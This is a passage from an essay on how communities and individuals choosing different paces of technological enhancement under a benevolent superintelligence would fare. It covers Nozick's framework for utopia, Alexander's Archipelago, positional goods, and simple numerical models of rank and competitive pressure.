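A whole country could try to create such surroundings by law, but Alexander thinks this leads to endless conflict. Liberal societies let people do as they like unless they harm others. Harm can be defined narrowly, as violence and theft, or broadly, to include indirect damage such as that done by a tobacco advertisement that makes smoking seem normal. Hardly anyone accepts the narrow definition, but the broad one lets every group call what it dislikes a harm, whether that is gay marriage or religious schools, and the stronger group wins. Enhancement would start many such quarrels, with some people arguing that enhanced minds destroy human equality and others that unenhanced voters endanger everyone. Alexander proposes extending tolerance from individuals to whole communities,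 so that each side can live by its own view somewhere.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

The philosopher Robert Nozick had worked out a more exact version forty years earlier, in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He begins with a thought experiment in which you imagine any world you like, including its people, and it comes into being. Everyone in it can then stay or leave for a world they imagine themselves, whose inhabitants can do the same. You can abandon your world too, if too many people have gone. Nozick calls a world an association if all its inhabitants are free to leave it in this way. An association is stable if no member can imagine another that they would rather belong to and that they believe would be stable.

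A stable association therefore cannot have a monarch who exploits everyone else, because the others would set up the same association without the monarch. More generally, a stable association contains no smaller group whose members would all be better off in an association of their own. Economists use a closely related idea, the core, to study which bargains will hold.

The earlier example of three people whose best paces are 1, 3 and 8 shows how this could sort people by pace. Suppose each person still loses the squared distance from their best pace, but now gains 2 for each companion. If all three live together at pace 4, the fastest gets 2 + 2 − 16 = −12 and would be better off alone, with 0. After that person leaves, the other two can settle on pace 2, where each gets 2 − 1 = 1, and no group can do better by rearranging itself. All three would stay together at pace 4 only if each companion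 were worth at least 8.

The split leaves the person in the middle worse off, with 1 instead of the 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 they had before. Nozick would say they have no claim against the person who left, because he denies that people have a right to a say in every decision that affects them. For example, if four men propose to the same woman, her answer matters a great deal to all of them, but they have no right to vote on it.

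He is less sure that stable associations exist at all. If a community of n people produced benefits of n², each member's share would be n, and people would keep moving to larger communities for ever. He also lists four ways in which the real world differs from the model:

- We can't create the people we would like to live with, so a community may never find enough members.
- Communities affect one another, and need ways to defend themselves and settle disputes.
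- It costs time and money to find out about other communities and to move.
- Some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

A superintelligence could make information and travel almost free, settle disputes, and tell people about other communities they could join. More worryingly, it could also create members to order. If the man without screens couldn't find 39 other households, the superintelligence might create them, with minds that want exactly what he wants. Nozick's model forbids imagining people who are bound to prefer your world, because you could then fill it with contented slaves. A real archipelago would need a similar rule.

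Even without invented members, people staying in a community is weak evidence that they like it. The philosopher Ralf Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that they may stay because moving is expensive or because someone is stopping them. The definition of stability also ignores how people came by their preferences, so a community that brainwashed its critics into contentment would count as stable. This becomes a practical problem once communities can edit minds. A slow community could remove its members' curiosity about the outside world, and a fast one could remove their nostalgia. Someone would have to check how people became content as well as whether they stay.

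Nozick has another argument for readers who think one kind of society is best for everybody. He says nobody could design that society just by thinking about it, so people should try many kinds and abandon those that fail. A superintelligence weakens this argument because it might foresee how each community would turn out, and trial and error is most useful to designers who know little. But Nozick relies more on the differences between people. He asks whether one kind of life could be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and Frank Sinatra. The existence of a superintelligence gives us no reason to think so. Nozick's framework allows progress but doesn't require it, and he says people are "free to stagnate if they wish".

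The political theorist Chandran Kukathas requires less of communities and of the authority above them than Nozick does. *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) starts from freedom of association and describes a free society as an archipelago of separate authorities that tolerate one another. In his view, a community's authority depends on its members accepting it and being free to leave. They need not have chosen it, and its rules need not be liberal. The common authority keeps the peace and does not promote a shared idea of justice. This fits existing communities better than Nozick's model does, since almost nobody chose the village they were born in. But a common authority that only keeps the peace would also leave alone a village whose members stay out of habit or fear.

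### Alexander's archipelago and a village that stops at 2026

Alexander gives the common authority more to do. In his story, a wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and offers a free ship to any group of like-minded friends large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Some groups found colonies based on religious virtue, others on pure capitalism or a ban on open boxes of donuts. The wizard then sets up a common government called UniGov. Under a benevolent superintelligence, the AI would usually be the guarantor that enforces the common rules between communities.

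In *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, an anonymous critic on the forum LessWrong objected, among other things, that a story in which a wizard removes every difficulty can't tell us anything about our own world. Other readers replied that Alexander had offered a model to think with, not a plan. Alexander had already written that it "doesn't look like a practical solution for real problems", though he thought it worth moving a little in that direction. The objection loses most of its force here because a superintelligence could do much of what the wizard does. The critic's questions about how UniGov would work become more important, because someone might have to answer them.

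A village of 2,600 people might allow the medicine of 2026 and nothing later. Buterin considers 2,600 a good size for a settlement. Longyearbyen, in the Norwegian Arctic, has that many people and supports about ten restaurants, an airport, a hospital and a school. When Buterin visited Próspera, a self-governing zone in Honduras with about 100 residents, the place where he stayed had one restaurant and no other amenities within walking distance.

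UniGov's most basic power is to prevent war. Every community contributes to a military whose only job is to stop invasions. The village could add very little to this force. Its neighbours might have much faster minds and weapons that no villager would recognise, so its safety would depend on a guarantor stronger than any of them. The common authority has few tasks, and supporters describe it as thin, but it must be the strongest power in existence. Even if the village stops at 2026, the authority must keep up with the frontier, the most advanced changes available to anyone.

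The LessWrong critic asks who would control this military, and notes that Alexander describes no checks and balances. The islanders love paying their taxes, but the critic reads Alexander as giving them no say in the government. Nozick also sets the problem aside, saying that he has nothing special to add to what others have written. If we assume a benevolent guarantor, villagers need not fear abuse, but they could still object to common rules they had no part in making. Bader accepts that Nozick's framework lets people choose their community but not the framework itself, and observes that any other framework would also be imposed on those who wanted a different one. Giving each community a vote on the common rules would partly remedy this, though groups might then split in two to get a second vote.

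UniGov also controls externalities. If one community's carbon emissions threaten the others, UniGov makes it stop, by force if necessary. The village's most obvious externality is infection. A disease might survive there after everyone else had eliminated it, and visitors could carry it out. The neighbours might demand that villagers take a newer vaccine. The guarantor could instead vaccinate the neighbours or test people at the border. It should try these measures first because they leave the village's rule intact. It would also have to keep out new diseases, since the village would have no treatment for one that first appeared in 2050.

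Some complaints are harder to classify. Suppose a daughter has moved away from the village, and her father dies there at 71 of a cancer that doctors outside could cure in an afternoon. The village's rule is one cause of her grief. If that grief counts as a harm, UniGov has to overrule the village, and other communities will bring similar complaints about their neighbours. The dispute over reading "harm" loosely then recurs within UniGov, which is far more powerful than any national government. If her grief doesn't count, someone has to explain why, and Alexander gives no test for deciding.

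Nozick thinks that being unhappy because nonconformists exist somewhere does not amount to being harmed by them. Bader gives a reason for drawing a similar line that doesn't rely on a theory of rights. Everyone's wishes about their own community can in principle be met together, but their wishes about other people's communities cannot. Someone who wants to become an upload and someone who wants nobody anywhere to become one can each have a community they like, but they can't both get everything they want. This seems a sensible place to draw the line, although it is hard on the daughter. It also leaves open what to do about a fast community that makes its neighbours poorer or more anxious without directly interfering with them.

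### Keeping news out

Alexander also lets each community decide how much outside information to let in. A group that wants to live without modern technology can stop anyone from bringing in televisions. This would help with the problem Yudkowsky raises, that people always know a shortcut is available. Villagers who don't want daily reminders of treatments they have given up could keep out advertisements and news. A community of mathematicians could ask outsiders not to tell them which conjectures have already been proved. Hanson thinks most of the cultural experiments Buterin praises are not nearly insulated enough to stay distinct for generations, which suggests that this power would be essential.

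Ignorance undermines the choice that is supposed to justify the village. A woman who joined in 2027 agreed to give up later medicine when that meant missing out on slightly better pills. By 2050 it might mean missing out on centuries of extra life. If the village has kept this from her, her earlier agreement doesn't show that she would choose to give up those centuries.

One compromise is to let the village control what news reaches people who haven't asked for it, while any adult can ask the guarantor in private what has changed. Membership could also lapse every ten years unless the person renews it after hearing a plain account of what they are giving up. This would briefly disturb the peace they came for. Private letters are harder to handle, because a daughter who leaves will write home about her new life, and the village can't keep that news out without reading people's mail.

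### People who take the benefits and leave

In Alexander's example, parents move to a community with high taxes and excellent education, then move away when their children have grown up. Communities can turn away obvious offenders, and UniGov charges the rest a higher tax in their new home. It either gives the money to their old community or keeps it so that, for example, a lesbian who has fled a strict Christian community doesn't have to subsidise that community.

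The village might face this problem with its surgeons. Suppose it spends fifteen years training a woman in the medicine of 2026, and at 35 she leaves to acquire a faster mind. A tax would repay the cost of her training, but the village couldn't hire a replacement from outside because nobody there practises that kind of medicine any more. The guarantor could send a machine that practises it, but the villagers may not want a superintelligence in their operating theatre.

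Nozick recognises that people may owe a debt to the community they wish to leave, for example if it paid for a surgeon's training on the explicit agreement that she would work there. Bader sees a conflict between Nozick's moral theory, which allows the community to enforce such a contract and make her stay, and his framework, which is supposed to put people in the communities they like best. A tax on leaving also penalises people for changing their minds about pace, so it should be no more than the community spent on them, and they should be able to pay it after they leave.

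Another manoeuvre would do the village more damage, though it would cost it no money. A man of 70 leaves for a month, has his ageing reversed, and asks to come home. If the village readmits him, others will follow, and its rule will soon affect only where people go for treatment. Alexander's design lets communities restrict immigration, so the village could refuse him. It probably has to refuse if it wants to remain the kind of place it is, even though he has lived there all his life and owes nobody anything.

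### Members who want a different pace

Suppose the man doesn't leave, but asks the village to let in a treatment from 2031 that would cure his cancer. Nozick thinks a community may refuse such exceptions. A small communist community, for example, can insist that everybody shares equally, because letting some members opt out would change what the others joined. He thinks a nation should let people opt out, but that a face-to-face community is different because its members can't avoid seeing how their neighbours live. On this view, the village doesn't violate the man's rights by refusing, even though he must then choose between his home and his life, because he has no right to other people's help in living differently among them.

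The village could avoid many such choices by setting a shared pace for fewer things. It could do so for screens, working hours and much faster minds, and leave most medicine to individuals. But some people want to grow old among others who are growing old, and for them even a hidden cure would break the agreement. If a village is meant for them, its founders should say so in the charter before anyone falls ill.

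Going slower than the village is easier, because its rule is only an upper limit and nobody has to take antibiotics. But going slower might be impossible in a community close to the frontier. If members with faster minds hold a meeting in four seconds, a person who thinks at ordinary speed can't take part, and the others may not be willing to wait what feels to them like weeks for a reply.

Communities also change their minds. Say that 60% of the villagers vote to move the limit from 2026 to 2036. Nozick admits that "If you don't like it here, leave" is a weaker reply to someone who has spent much of their life in a place than "don't join" is to a newcomer. He proposes that people agree, when they enter, on the compensation they will get if the community departs from a specified structure. They could use the money to move. It wouldn't replace the neighbours they left behind, but a superintelligence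 could build houses for the 1,040 people who lost the vote, so that they could start again together somewhere else.

The LessWrong critic expects this kind of splitting to continue until most communities have one or two members, because few people like having rules applied to them and anyone facing punishment could found a new island. But the critic also says that colonies will have to be large to support themselves, and that people will put up with oppression to get the goods these colonies produce. A superintelligence that supplied everyone with goods would free people from that kind of oppression and make splitting easier. The value people place on each other's company would then hold communities together, as in the example of the three people.

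That attachment seems strong. Alexander notes that Americans can move between fifty states with different taxes, schools, crime rates and gun laws, but few do so for political reasons. Americans also often threaten to move to Canada, but very few go. People have property, jobs, friends and families where they are, which makes endless splitting less likely but also makes the freedom to leave a weaker protection than it appears. Alexander hopes that oppressive communities would have to improve or lose their workers, yet he sees little sign that competition for residents has changed the policies of American states. A superintelligence could pay for the journey and provide a house and an income, but people would still leave their friends behind.

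Founding these communities raises a related problem. Alexander's colonists sail to empty islands, and only people who agree with a colony's charter join it. When a superintelligence arrives, people will already be living in towns whose residents disagree about pace. If half of a town wants to stop at 2026, somebody has to decide which half keeps the town. New land would ease the conflict, but the people most likely to want a slow life may also be the ones who least want to move.

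### Attempts to build new communities

People have begun to try parts of the idea on a small scale. In 2023, Buterin brought about 200 people to Montenegro for two months to live in a temporary town called Zuzalu. He considers it a success, and others have copied it. But he noticed that later versions tended to become shorter, narrower and more generic, until they were almost ordinary conferences. Interest in new forms of government and legal independence often faded too. He now recommends permanent sites, along with zones where a country allows different laws.

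His essay is about communities that people could build with today's technology. He mentions superintelligent AI only in passing, as an example of how business and politics are most frightening on a large scale. He doesn't expect most people ever to live in such communities, but he thinks they are a fairly safe outlet for people with radical ideas, who might otherwise try to take over a whole country.

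Buterin and Alexander disagree about why there are so few close-knit communities now. As Buterin reports it, Alexander thinks the world isn't rich enough yet, and that more will appear when it becomes cheap to move people to places built for them. Buterin thinks somebody also has to create a culture, which is difficult and brings little profit. A superintelligence would remove the shortage of money, but it might be less help with the culture. As a teenager, Buterin tried to design a language better than English. It was elegant for the sentences he had planned for, but took three times as long as English to express anything else. A superintelligence would presumably design a better language, but people would still have to want to speak it.

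New communities also affect the people who don't join. RadicalxChange's *Secret Societies, Network States, Burning Man, Zuzalu, and More* warns that such projects can weaken the society around them by "a thousand cuts" as people withdraw from shared obligations. The middle person's loss in the three-person example is a simple case of this.

Bhutan is building perhaps the closest thing to an archipelago of different paces. According to Buterin, the government plans to allow foreigners and thirty-storey towers in one part of the country, the Gelephu Mindfulness City on the Indian border, while limiting the risk to the culture of the rest. It also wants Bhutanese people to find better opportunities in the city without having to emigrate. These aims are in tension, because the more Bhutanese work in the city, the more of its way of life they are likely to bring home.

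## Positional losses: how slow adopters fall behind when nothing is taken from them

Suppose the village that stops at 2026 has a doctor whom people from the surrounding towns used to consult. In 2050 she is as good at medicine as ever, and she still has her house, her savings and her patients in the village. But nobody comes from the towns any more, because doctors there can cure things she can't, and the organisers of medical conferences have stopped inviting her to speak. Her loss is positional, which means that it happened because others moved ahead, although nobody took anything from her. Her experience is a reason to doubt that one person's pace does no harm to others, as the case for free choice assumed.

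### Scarce goods and relative standing

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never clearly defined it. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs his meaning as scarce goods whose supply can't be increased much, at least for some time, without lowering their quality. Nobody can paint more Old Masters or add much natural seashore. Other limits are social, as when tourists discover a quiet holiday spot and it stops being quiet. Economic growth can give everyone more shirts but not a house on the best beach, so who gets the house depends on how they rank against others, usually in income.

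Philosophers more often use Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift's 2006 definition, in which the value of a positional good to the people who have it depends on how much they have compared with others. Legal representation is one of their examples. A competent lawyer is worth much less against a brilliant lawyer than against another competent one.

Tyssedal argues that scarcity is often the more basic of the two ideas, because people need to be ahead in one thing mainly when something else is in short supply. If ten families want to live by the sea and there are only three houses there, they will compete for the houses even if none of them cares about status. This matters for slow adopters, who might otherwise be told that their only problem is envy.

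### A degree in the job queue

Imagine a town with 20 attractive jobs and 100 applicants. Employers hire whoever has the highest qualification. At first only 20 applicants, including Ana, have a degree, and all 20 get jobs. Then 30 of the others earn a higher degree. Employers fill all 20 jobs from this group, and Ana doesn't get one.

A slow adopter with a chemistry degree knows as much chemistry as before. She can still follow an article about her mother's illness, and she may still enjoy reading it. But her degree no longer helps her compete for jobs.

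Ana's rank has also dropped, from the top 20 to somewhere between 31st and 50th. If the town had 60 such jobs, she would have lost rank and still been hired. Losing the job hurts her even if she never compares herself with anyone. Envy is a separate problem, since she might envy a neighbour who inherits a fortune even though the inheritance doesn't lower her rank or take away a job. A superintelligence that wanted to help Ana would need to know which of these was troubling her, because more jobs would solve the job loss but might do nothing about her rank or her envy.

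Comparison can also make people enjoy what they have less, even when they aren't competing with anyone. Tyssedal gives the example of headphones that sound worse once their owner has tried a better pair. A villager who spent a weekend with sharper eyesight might find her own dull afterwards, even if she didn't mind having the weakest eyes in the country.

Only some changes leave other people behind in this way. Bostrom (2003), in *Human Genetic Enhancements*, contrasts height with health. Tall men in Western societies earn more on average, so parents have a reason to want tall sons, but if everybody grew two inches, nobody would be better off. Health is good for a person however healthy the neighbours are, and it also protects the neighbours, because someone who can't catch an infection can't pass it on. Intelligence has both kinds of effect. Bostrom says a cleverer person takes a high-status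 position that someone else would have had, but is also better company and pays more tax.

Brighouse and Swift would add that even health has a competitive side, because healthy people compete better for jobs. Still, the villagers have little reason to mind if the towns get rid of malaria, but more if the towns raise the standard for being listened to.

People who accept enhancements can fall behind too. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, argues that if the technology keeps improving quickly, each enhanced generation risks losing out to the next, perhaps by its early twenties. Someone who took every upgrade available at 20 and none afterward would be a slow adopter at 40.

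### The three people again

This example uses the same three people, whose best paces are 1, 3 and 8, but ignores the value of company. Each person loses the square of the distance between their pace and their best pace. Each also loses 2 for every unit by which they trail the average pace of the other two, or gains 2 for every unit by which they lead it.

If all three live at their best pace, the slowest is 4.5 units behind the other two's average of 5.5 and loses 9. The middle person is 1.5 units behind the others' average of 4.5 and loses 3. The fastest is 6 units ahead of the others' average of 2 and gains 12. At a common pace of 4, nobody leads or trails, so the results are still −9, −1 and −16.

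Free choice still gives the higher total, 0 against −26. In this model it always will, however much people care about rank, because the gains and losses from rank cancel out. But the person in the middle now does better under the common pace. The slowest person loses 9 either way, because under free choice the benefit of living at the right speed is equal to the loss in standing. If each unit were worth more than 2, the slowest would prefer the common pace too.

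Moving faster would help the slowest person only slightly. Catching up with the average pace of 5.5 would remove a loss of 9 but add one of 20.25. If the others keep their paces, the slowest person's best move is to a pace of 2, which cuts the loss only from 9 to 8. If the superintelligence assigned everyone their best pace instead of letting them choose, the paces would be the same, and so would the losses, because they come from people living at different speeds.

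The model assumes that leading feels as good as trailing feels bad, which probably makes free choice look better than it is. If trailing feels twice as bad as leading feels good, the results are −18, −6 and 12, for a total of −12. This is still better than the common pace's total of −26, which would be the higher of the two only if trailing felt more than three times as bad as leading feels good.

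On the other hand, the model leaves out everything useful that the fastest person might invent. If those inventions were worth 2 to the person in the middle, free choice would leave that person no worse off than the common pace would. That seems easy for a society near the frontier to achieve, at least if the slower people are willing to use what it invents, which the people in the doctor's village are not.

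### How much people care about rank

The figure of 2 per unit is invented, and nobody knows the real one. The best-known study of whether people would pay for rank is a 1998 survey by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway. They asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose one world from each pair of imaginary worlds. In one pair, prices were the same, but you earned either $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the $50,000 world, giving up half the income to be ahead.

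Respondents cared most about being ahead in attractiveness and in praise from a supervisor, and least about being ahead in holiday time. According to the summary Robin Hanson quotes in *Mea Culpa*, they gave more positional answers when choosing for a child than for themselves, and students gave more than faculty or staff did.

Later research suggests that the Harvard figure for income may be too high. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, put similar questions to 1,552 people in Germany and let them say that they had no preference. Respondents could choose a world where they received 3,000 euros a month and others received 2,000, or one where they received 4,000 and others received 6,000. Only 32.8% chose the first, even though being ahead meant giving up a quarter of their income instead of half, as in the Harvard question. The share choosing the relative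 advantage was 25.3% for leisure and 16.4% for debt. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one.

Behringer and colleagues also tested whether these answers are related to comparing oneself with others, as earlier researchers had mostly assumed. People who said they often made such comparisons were more likely to choose the world in which they were ahead, for everything except debt. There was also some sign that people who were satisfied with their income were more willing to give up some of it for rank. If so, the figure for income may be too low for a world of abundance, where nobody needs the extra thousand euros.

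Choices between imaginary worlds show that many people would give up something to be ahead of others, but not why. Some respondents may not believe that a house by the sea would cost the same if everyone else had twice their money, so they may have been thinking about whether they could afford the house rather than whether they were ahead. The answers also don't show how unhappy people would be if they did fall behind.

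A reader of *Mea Culpa* took the survey results seriously but wanted to compare what people say with what they do, for example in migration. People who move from a poor country to a rich one often gain income and lose rank, yet many people want to move. In another discussion of the survey, someone described immigrants to Canada who earned more than before but were despondent for a while because their social position had dropped. These observations are compatible, because people can think a move is worth making and still be unhappy about the status they lost.

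People may also want only a small lead. Based on Solnick's later research, the University of Vermont suggested "just ahead of the Joneses" as a catchphrase for what Americans want. If the fastest of the three people gained nothing extra from a lead beyond two units, their gain from being ahead would be 4 instead of 12, and the total under free choice would be −8. The slower two would lose as much as before, so part of their loss would benefit nobody.

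All this evidence concerns people whose neighbours have one and a half times or twice as much as they do. Nobody has studied how it feels to live beside someone who thinks a thousand times faster. People might find it crushing, or they might envy that person no more than most people envy a racehorse for its speed.

### What stays scarce when goods are plentiful

A benevolent superintelligence could make sure Ana had everything a salary buys. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) imagines a world that has gone further, where human work serves no practical purpose and people can reshape human nature. Even there, some things would be out of reach, such as coming first in a contest, which not everyone can do. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives this example when discussing the book in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025).

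People might pay even more attention to positional goods than they do now, because they would have fewer other worries. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left* cites Hirsch's argument that people want proportionately more of these goods as they get richer, and suggests that this may continue in an AI utopia. Its examples include housing and tickets to the most popular events.

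Slow adopters would do worse in some contests than in others. Land might be a small problem, because a superintelligence could build islands with excellent beaches, and a family that already lives on a cove could stay there as long as nobody made them sell. But slow adopters who want a particular cove they don't own would have to outbid people who may have become much richer.

Slow adopters could lose status or gain it. Alfano and Maffettone (2025), in *A world without work?*, argue that as long as people care about status, there will be demand for human labour even when machines can produce goods without it. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas similarly argues that richer people want relationships and exclusivity as well as more commodities. Bread baked by an unaltered human might then become more prestigious as unaltered humans became rarer, and the village could become fashionable.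 Its people might not enjoy this, because visitors who photograph a baker for being unaltered aren't quite giving him the respect he had as the best baker in the district.

Finding a partner is a harder case. A man of sixty who looks his age is at a disadvantage in a city where everyone else looks twenty-five. A superintelligence can't correct that by supplying more of something, unless it creates people to love him, and the archipelago's rule against filling communities with members made to order should apply here too. He would have better prospects in a village where other people look sixty.

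Political influence is scarce because one person can't have more of it without others having less. Equal votes protect part of each person's share, but they don't help a villager argue at a public meeting against someone who can read every study on the subject in a few minutes.

### Being overshadowed

The doctor's pride came partly from being needed. Yudkowsky discusses this in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), using the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. People there live for about four hundred years in health and plenty, while superintelligent machines called Minds run the ships and the main centres of population. The people want to feel useful, so they help less advanced civilisations, but the Minds could do this better and faster. Yudkowsky finds the same flaw in the *Narnia* stories, where four children supposedly defeat the White Witch with the help of the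 lion Aslan, who could have done it without them.

He then asks whether readers would prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds nearby. He gives the answer a lot of weight, though he doesn't think it settles the matter. He suggests keeping superintelligences off the "playing field" where people live their lives, or else giving human-level minds different emotions. Existing people could meanwhile grow more intelligent at a rate that suited them.

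A superintelligence in charge of everything would overshadow people whatever pace they chose. But a reader of the essay noticed that letting people choose their pace creates the same problem even if the superintelligence doesn't compete with them. Different rates will suit different people, and among six billion of them somebody will want to go "really really fast". That person could soon make everyone else's efforts unnecessary. The reader considered a rule that nobody may get much smarter much faster than the rest, but thought that restricting one person's intelligence because another isn't ready for it would be "an odd moral stance".

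Another reader argued that slow people would always have something worth doing because of comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. A reply gave the example of a Mind that can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human who can make one of either. If the Mind divides its year equally, it makes 500 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. With the human's help there are 501 widgets, and the extra one may be useful but is far from being needed.

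People could arrange to be needed. Scott Alexander, discussing *Deep Utopia* in *Book Review*, describes a scheme in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber makes a real difference to somebody's happiness. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky and suggests sport as a more natural version. A goalkeeper's teammates need her to save the penalty because the rules don't let a machine take her place.

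Friends and relatives need each other without any rule requiring it. A woman who wants her father at her wedding doesn't want a cleverer father instead. Relationships like this are probably the best protection slow adopters have against feeling superfluous. The relationships are not completely safe, though, because a daughter with a much faster mind may come to find her father's conversation very slow.

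### Leagues, smaller circles and taxes

Sport already separates mismatched competitors. Boxers fight in weight classes, and veterans run against veterans. Slow adopters could likewise have their own chess tournaments, literary prizes and medical societies, and a superintelligence could make sure that nobody entered with a hidden upgrade. Separate leagues protect rank quite well. They protect attention less well, since spectators may prefer the top league, and they don't help where outsiders need the best performance. A doctor who adopts slowly could win a prize for medicine as practised in 2026, but patients she couldn't cure would still go to a doctor with newer abilities.

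Smaller communities would make it easier to stand out. In *Dunbar's Function* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that human minds evolved for groups of at most a few hundred people, and that we now compare ourselves with the whole planet, partly because the media constantly report on the richest and most beautiful people alive. It was easier to be the best at something important in a band of hunter-gatherers. With invented numbers, up to one person in five can be the best at something in a group of 50 that values ten skills, compared with at most one in 800,000 in a world of eight billion that values 10,000 skills.

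Inventing more skills helps only up to a point. Yudkowsky thinks a specialty should arise because there is too much for one person to learn, not because too many people want to be special. Being the best at Go means something if many people play it, but being the best at "playing tennis using a football" feels artificial, even though it is easier.

An archipelago could supply communities of the right size, but their members would also have to compare themselves mainly with each other. A reader with experience of academic life described star academics for whom hardly anyone counts except other high-achieving academics, so the few people they compare themselves with are the most discouraging ones. People in a slow community could avoid this more easily if little news arrived from the frontier, but keeping news out has the drawbacks already described.

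Removing the desire for rank would be more direct. Yudkowsky is inclined to agree that this desire is one of the least pleasant sides of human nature, but here too he would start by changing people's surroundings. Removing the desire is also a strange solution to offer a slow community, because people who have refused to alter their minds would have to alter them to be comfortable with that choice.

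Taxes could reduce positional losses without altering anyone's mind. The economist Robert Frank has argued for taxing consumption to discourage wasteful contests over rank, and Bostrom, who cites him, suggests that a progressive consumption tax might reduce spending on enhancements that bring only a competitive advantage. In the example of the three people, when one person's pace rises by one unit, the average that each of the other two faces rises by half a unit. Each of them loses 1 as a result, so a tax equal to the total harm would be 2 per unit. At paces of 1, 3 and 8, the tax raises 24, and each person gets back an equal share of 8.

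| Arrangement | Best pace 1 | Best pace 3 | Best pace 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pace of 4 | −9 | −1 | −16 | −26 |
| Free choice | −9 | −3 | 12 | 0 |
| Free choice with the tax | −3 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

With the tax, nobody is worse off than under the common pace, and two of the three are much better off. This is the example's most encouraging result, but it depends on two assumptions that may not hold.

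The guarantor can tax only the changes that put other people at a disadvantage. A tax on pace in general would also discourage people from getting healthier, which hardly harms anyone. Bostrom thinks there may be a case for subsidising intelligence if its benefits to others outweigh the harm to their competitive position, though he admits that the balance can be hard to judge even for a single enhancement. A superintelligence would judge it better, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give to hurt pride, and people would disagree about that.

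The other assumption is that the payment is worth something to the person who gets it. If a superintelligence gives everyone material goods for free, more money would buy little that people don't already have. The payment would have to be something scarce, such as a better place in the queue for a house on the shore. The doctor might be glad of the house, but it wouldn't bring back her patients from the towns.

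It may be simpler to stop awarding some goods by rank. A town can allocate beach houses by lottery, or let families take turns. A court can give both sides equally good lawyers. This doesn't work when the good depends on somebody's free choice, as with friends, partners and admirers, or when rank is a fair sign of who will do a job best.

### Whether lost rank is a harm

Someone might accept all this and still say the doctor has no complaint. Her former patients didn't owe her their business, and the other doctors didn't learn new treatments to spite her. Nozick gives the example of a woman with four suitors, who have no right to vote on whom she marries. On his view, people may lose a great deal through others' choices without anyone having wronged them.

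Nozick did take the loss itself seriously. Elsewhere in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he imagines a man in an isolated mountain village who can sink 15 basketball shots out of 150, when everyone else there can sink only one. The man and his neighbours think he is very good until Jerry West, one of the best players in the world, comes along. Nozick concludes that people have no standard for doing something well apart from how well others do it. He doubts that equality would cure low self-esteem, because people who became equal in one respect would start comparing themselves in another. He thinks a society does better if its members disagree about what is worth being good at, so that most can value something they do well.

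That is a good argument for an archipelago, where one island can admire mathematicians and another gardeners. It is weaker when the advantage is greater intelligence, which makes a person better at many things at once. Jerry West beats the villager at basketball but may be a poor gardener. A neighbour with a vastly better mind might be better at basketball strategy, gardening and chess, and also be more thoughtful company. Slow adopters would need to value things that being faster doesn't improve, such as keeping up a tradition or growing old with the same friends. Religious communities often do this already, so it is possible, but it may not suit ambitious surgeons.

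If losing rank is a harm, that seems to be a reason to hold fast people back. In the example, slowing the fastest person from 8 to 7 means they lose 3 and each of the others gains 1. The total drops slightly, but someone who gives extra weight to the worst-off might still approve. Freiman (2014) explains in *Priority and Position* that this reasoning doesn't require believing that equality is good in itself. Caring how well each person's life goes is enough, because with positional goods that depends on what others have.

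The reasoning is weakest when changing faster brings benefits other than rank. If the fastest person's most recent change includes a cure for her arthritis, the others would be asking her to stay in pain so that they could feel less far behind. A guarantor should probably refuse that request, though the refusal would be easier to justify if it had first tried lotteries, leagues and compensation.

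The reply that nobody wronged the slow person is also stronger in some cases than in others. It is convincing about the doctor's reputation, because people are free to admire whom they like. It is less convincing about the house by the sea. A rule decides whether the house goes to the highest bidder, the family that has waited longest or the winner of a lottery, and in an archipelago the guarantor may have to choose or enforce that rule. A family that loses the house because others have become faster and richer can fairly ask why the guarantor chose an auction. Slow people have the strongest claim when they lose legal and political standing, because agreeing to live without the newest medicine did not mean agreeing to lose every lawsuit against people who had it.

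## Pressure to keep up with people who change faster

Someone who falls behind can accept the loss, as the village doctor did, or try to keep up. Many people would probably try to keep up, accepting changes they don't much want because staying as they are has become worse. The case for letting people choose their own pace assumed that refusing an offer leaves a person no worse off, but that becomes less true each time somebody else accepts.

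Pressure to keep up can come from competition for position. If two singers want the same part, for example, each may alter her voice in case the other does. The pressure can also come from network effects, where a tool or language becomes more useful as more people use it, and people without it miss out. Or old options may disappear, as when a bank closes its last counter because few customers still use it. These pressures need different remedies, since a law that kept the counter open would not help the singers.

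### A race between the three people

In the example of the three people whose best paces are 1, 3 and 8, each could do slightly better by going faster than their best pace. So far, the example has treated free choice as everyone staying at their best pace. As before, each person loses the square of the distance from their best pace, and gains or loses 2 for every unit by which they lead or trail the others' average.

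Someone who speeds up by one unit gains 2 in rank and loses 1 by living too fast, for a net gain of 1. If they sped up by two units, they would gain 4 and lose 4, which is no better than not speeding up at all. One unit is the best choice whatever the others do, so all three choose it, and their paces become 2, 4 and 9. Their relative positions haven't changed, but each has lost 1.

The same calculation works however much people care about rank. Let c be the penalty for each unit behind and the reward for each unit ahead. Someone who goes d units faster than their best pace changes their result by cd − d², which is highest when d = c/2. So everyone speeds up by c/2, the gains in rank cancel out, and each person ends up worse off by c²/4. If people cared twice as much about rank, they would overshoot twice as far and lose four times as much.

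| Arrangement | Best pace 1 | Best pace 3 | Best pace 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pace of 4 | −9 | −1 | −16 | −26 |
| Everyone at their best pace | −9 | −3 | 12 | 0 |
| Everyone speeds up by 1 | −10 | −4 | 11 | −3 |

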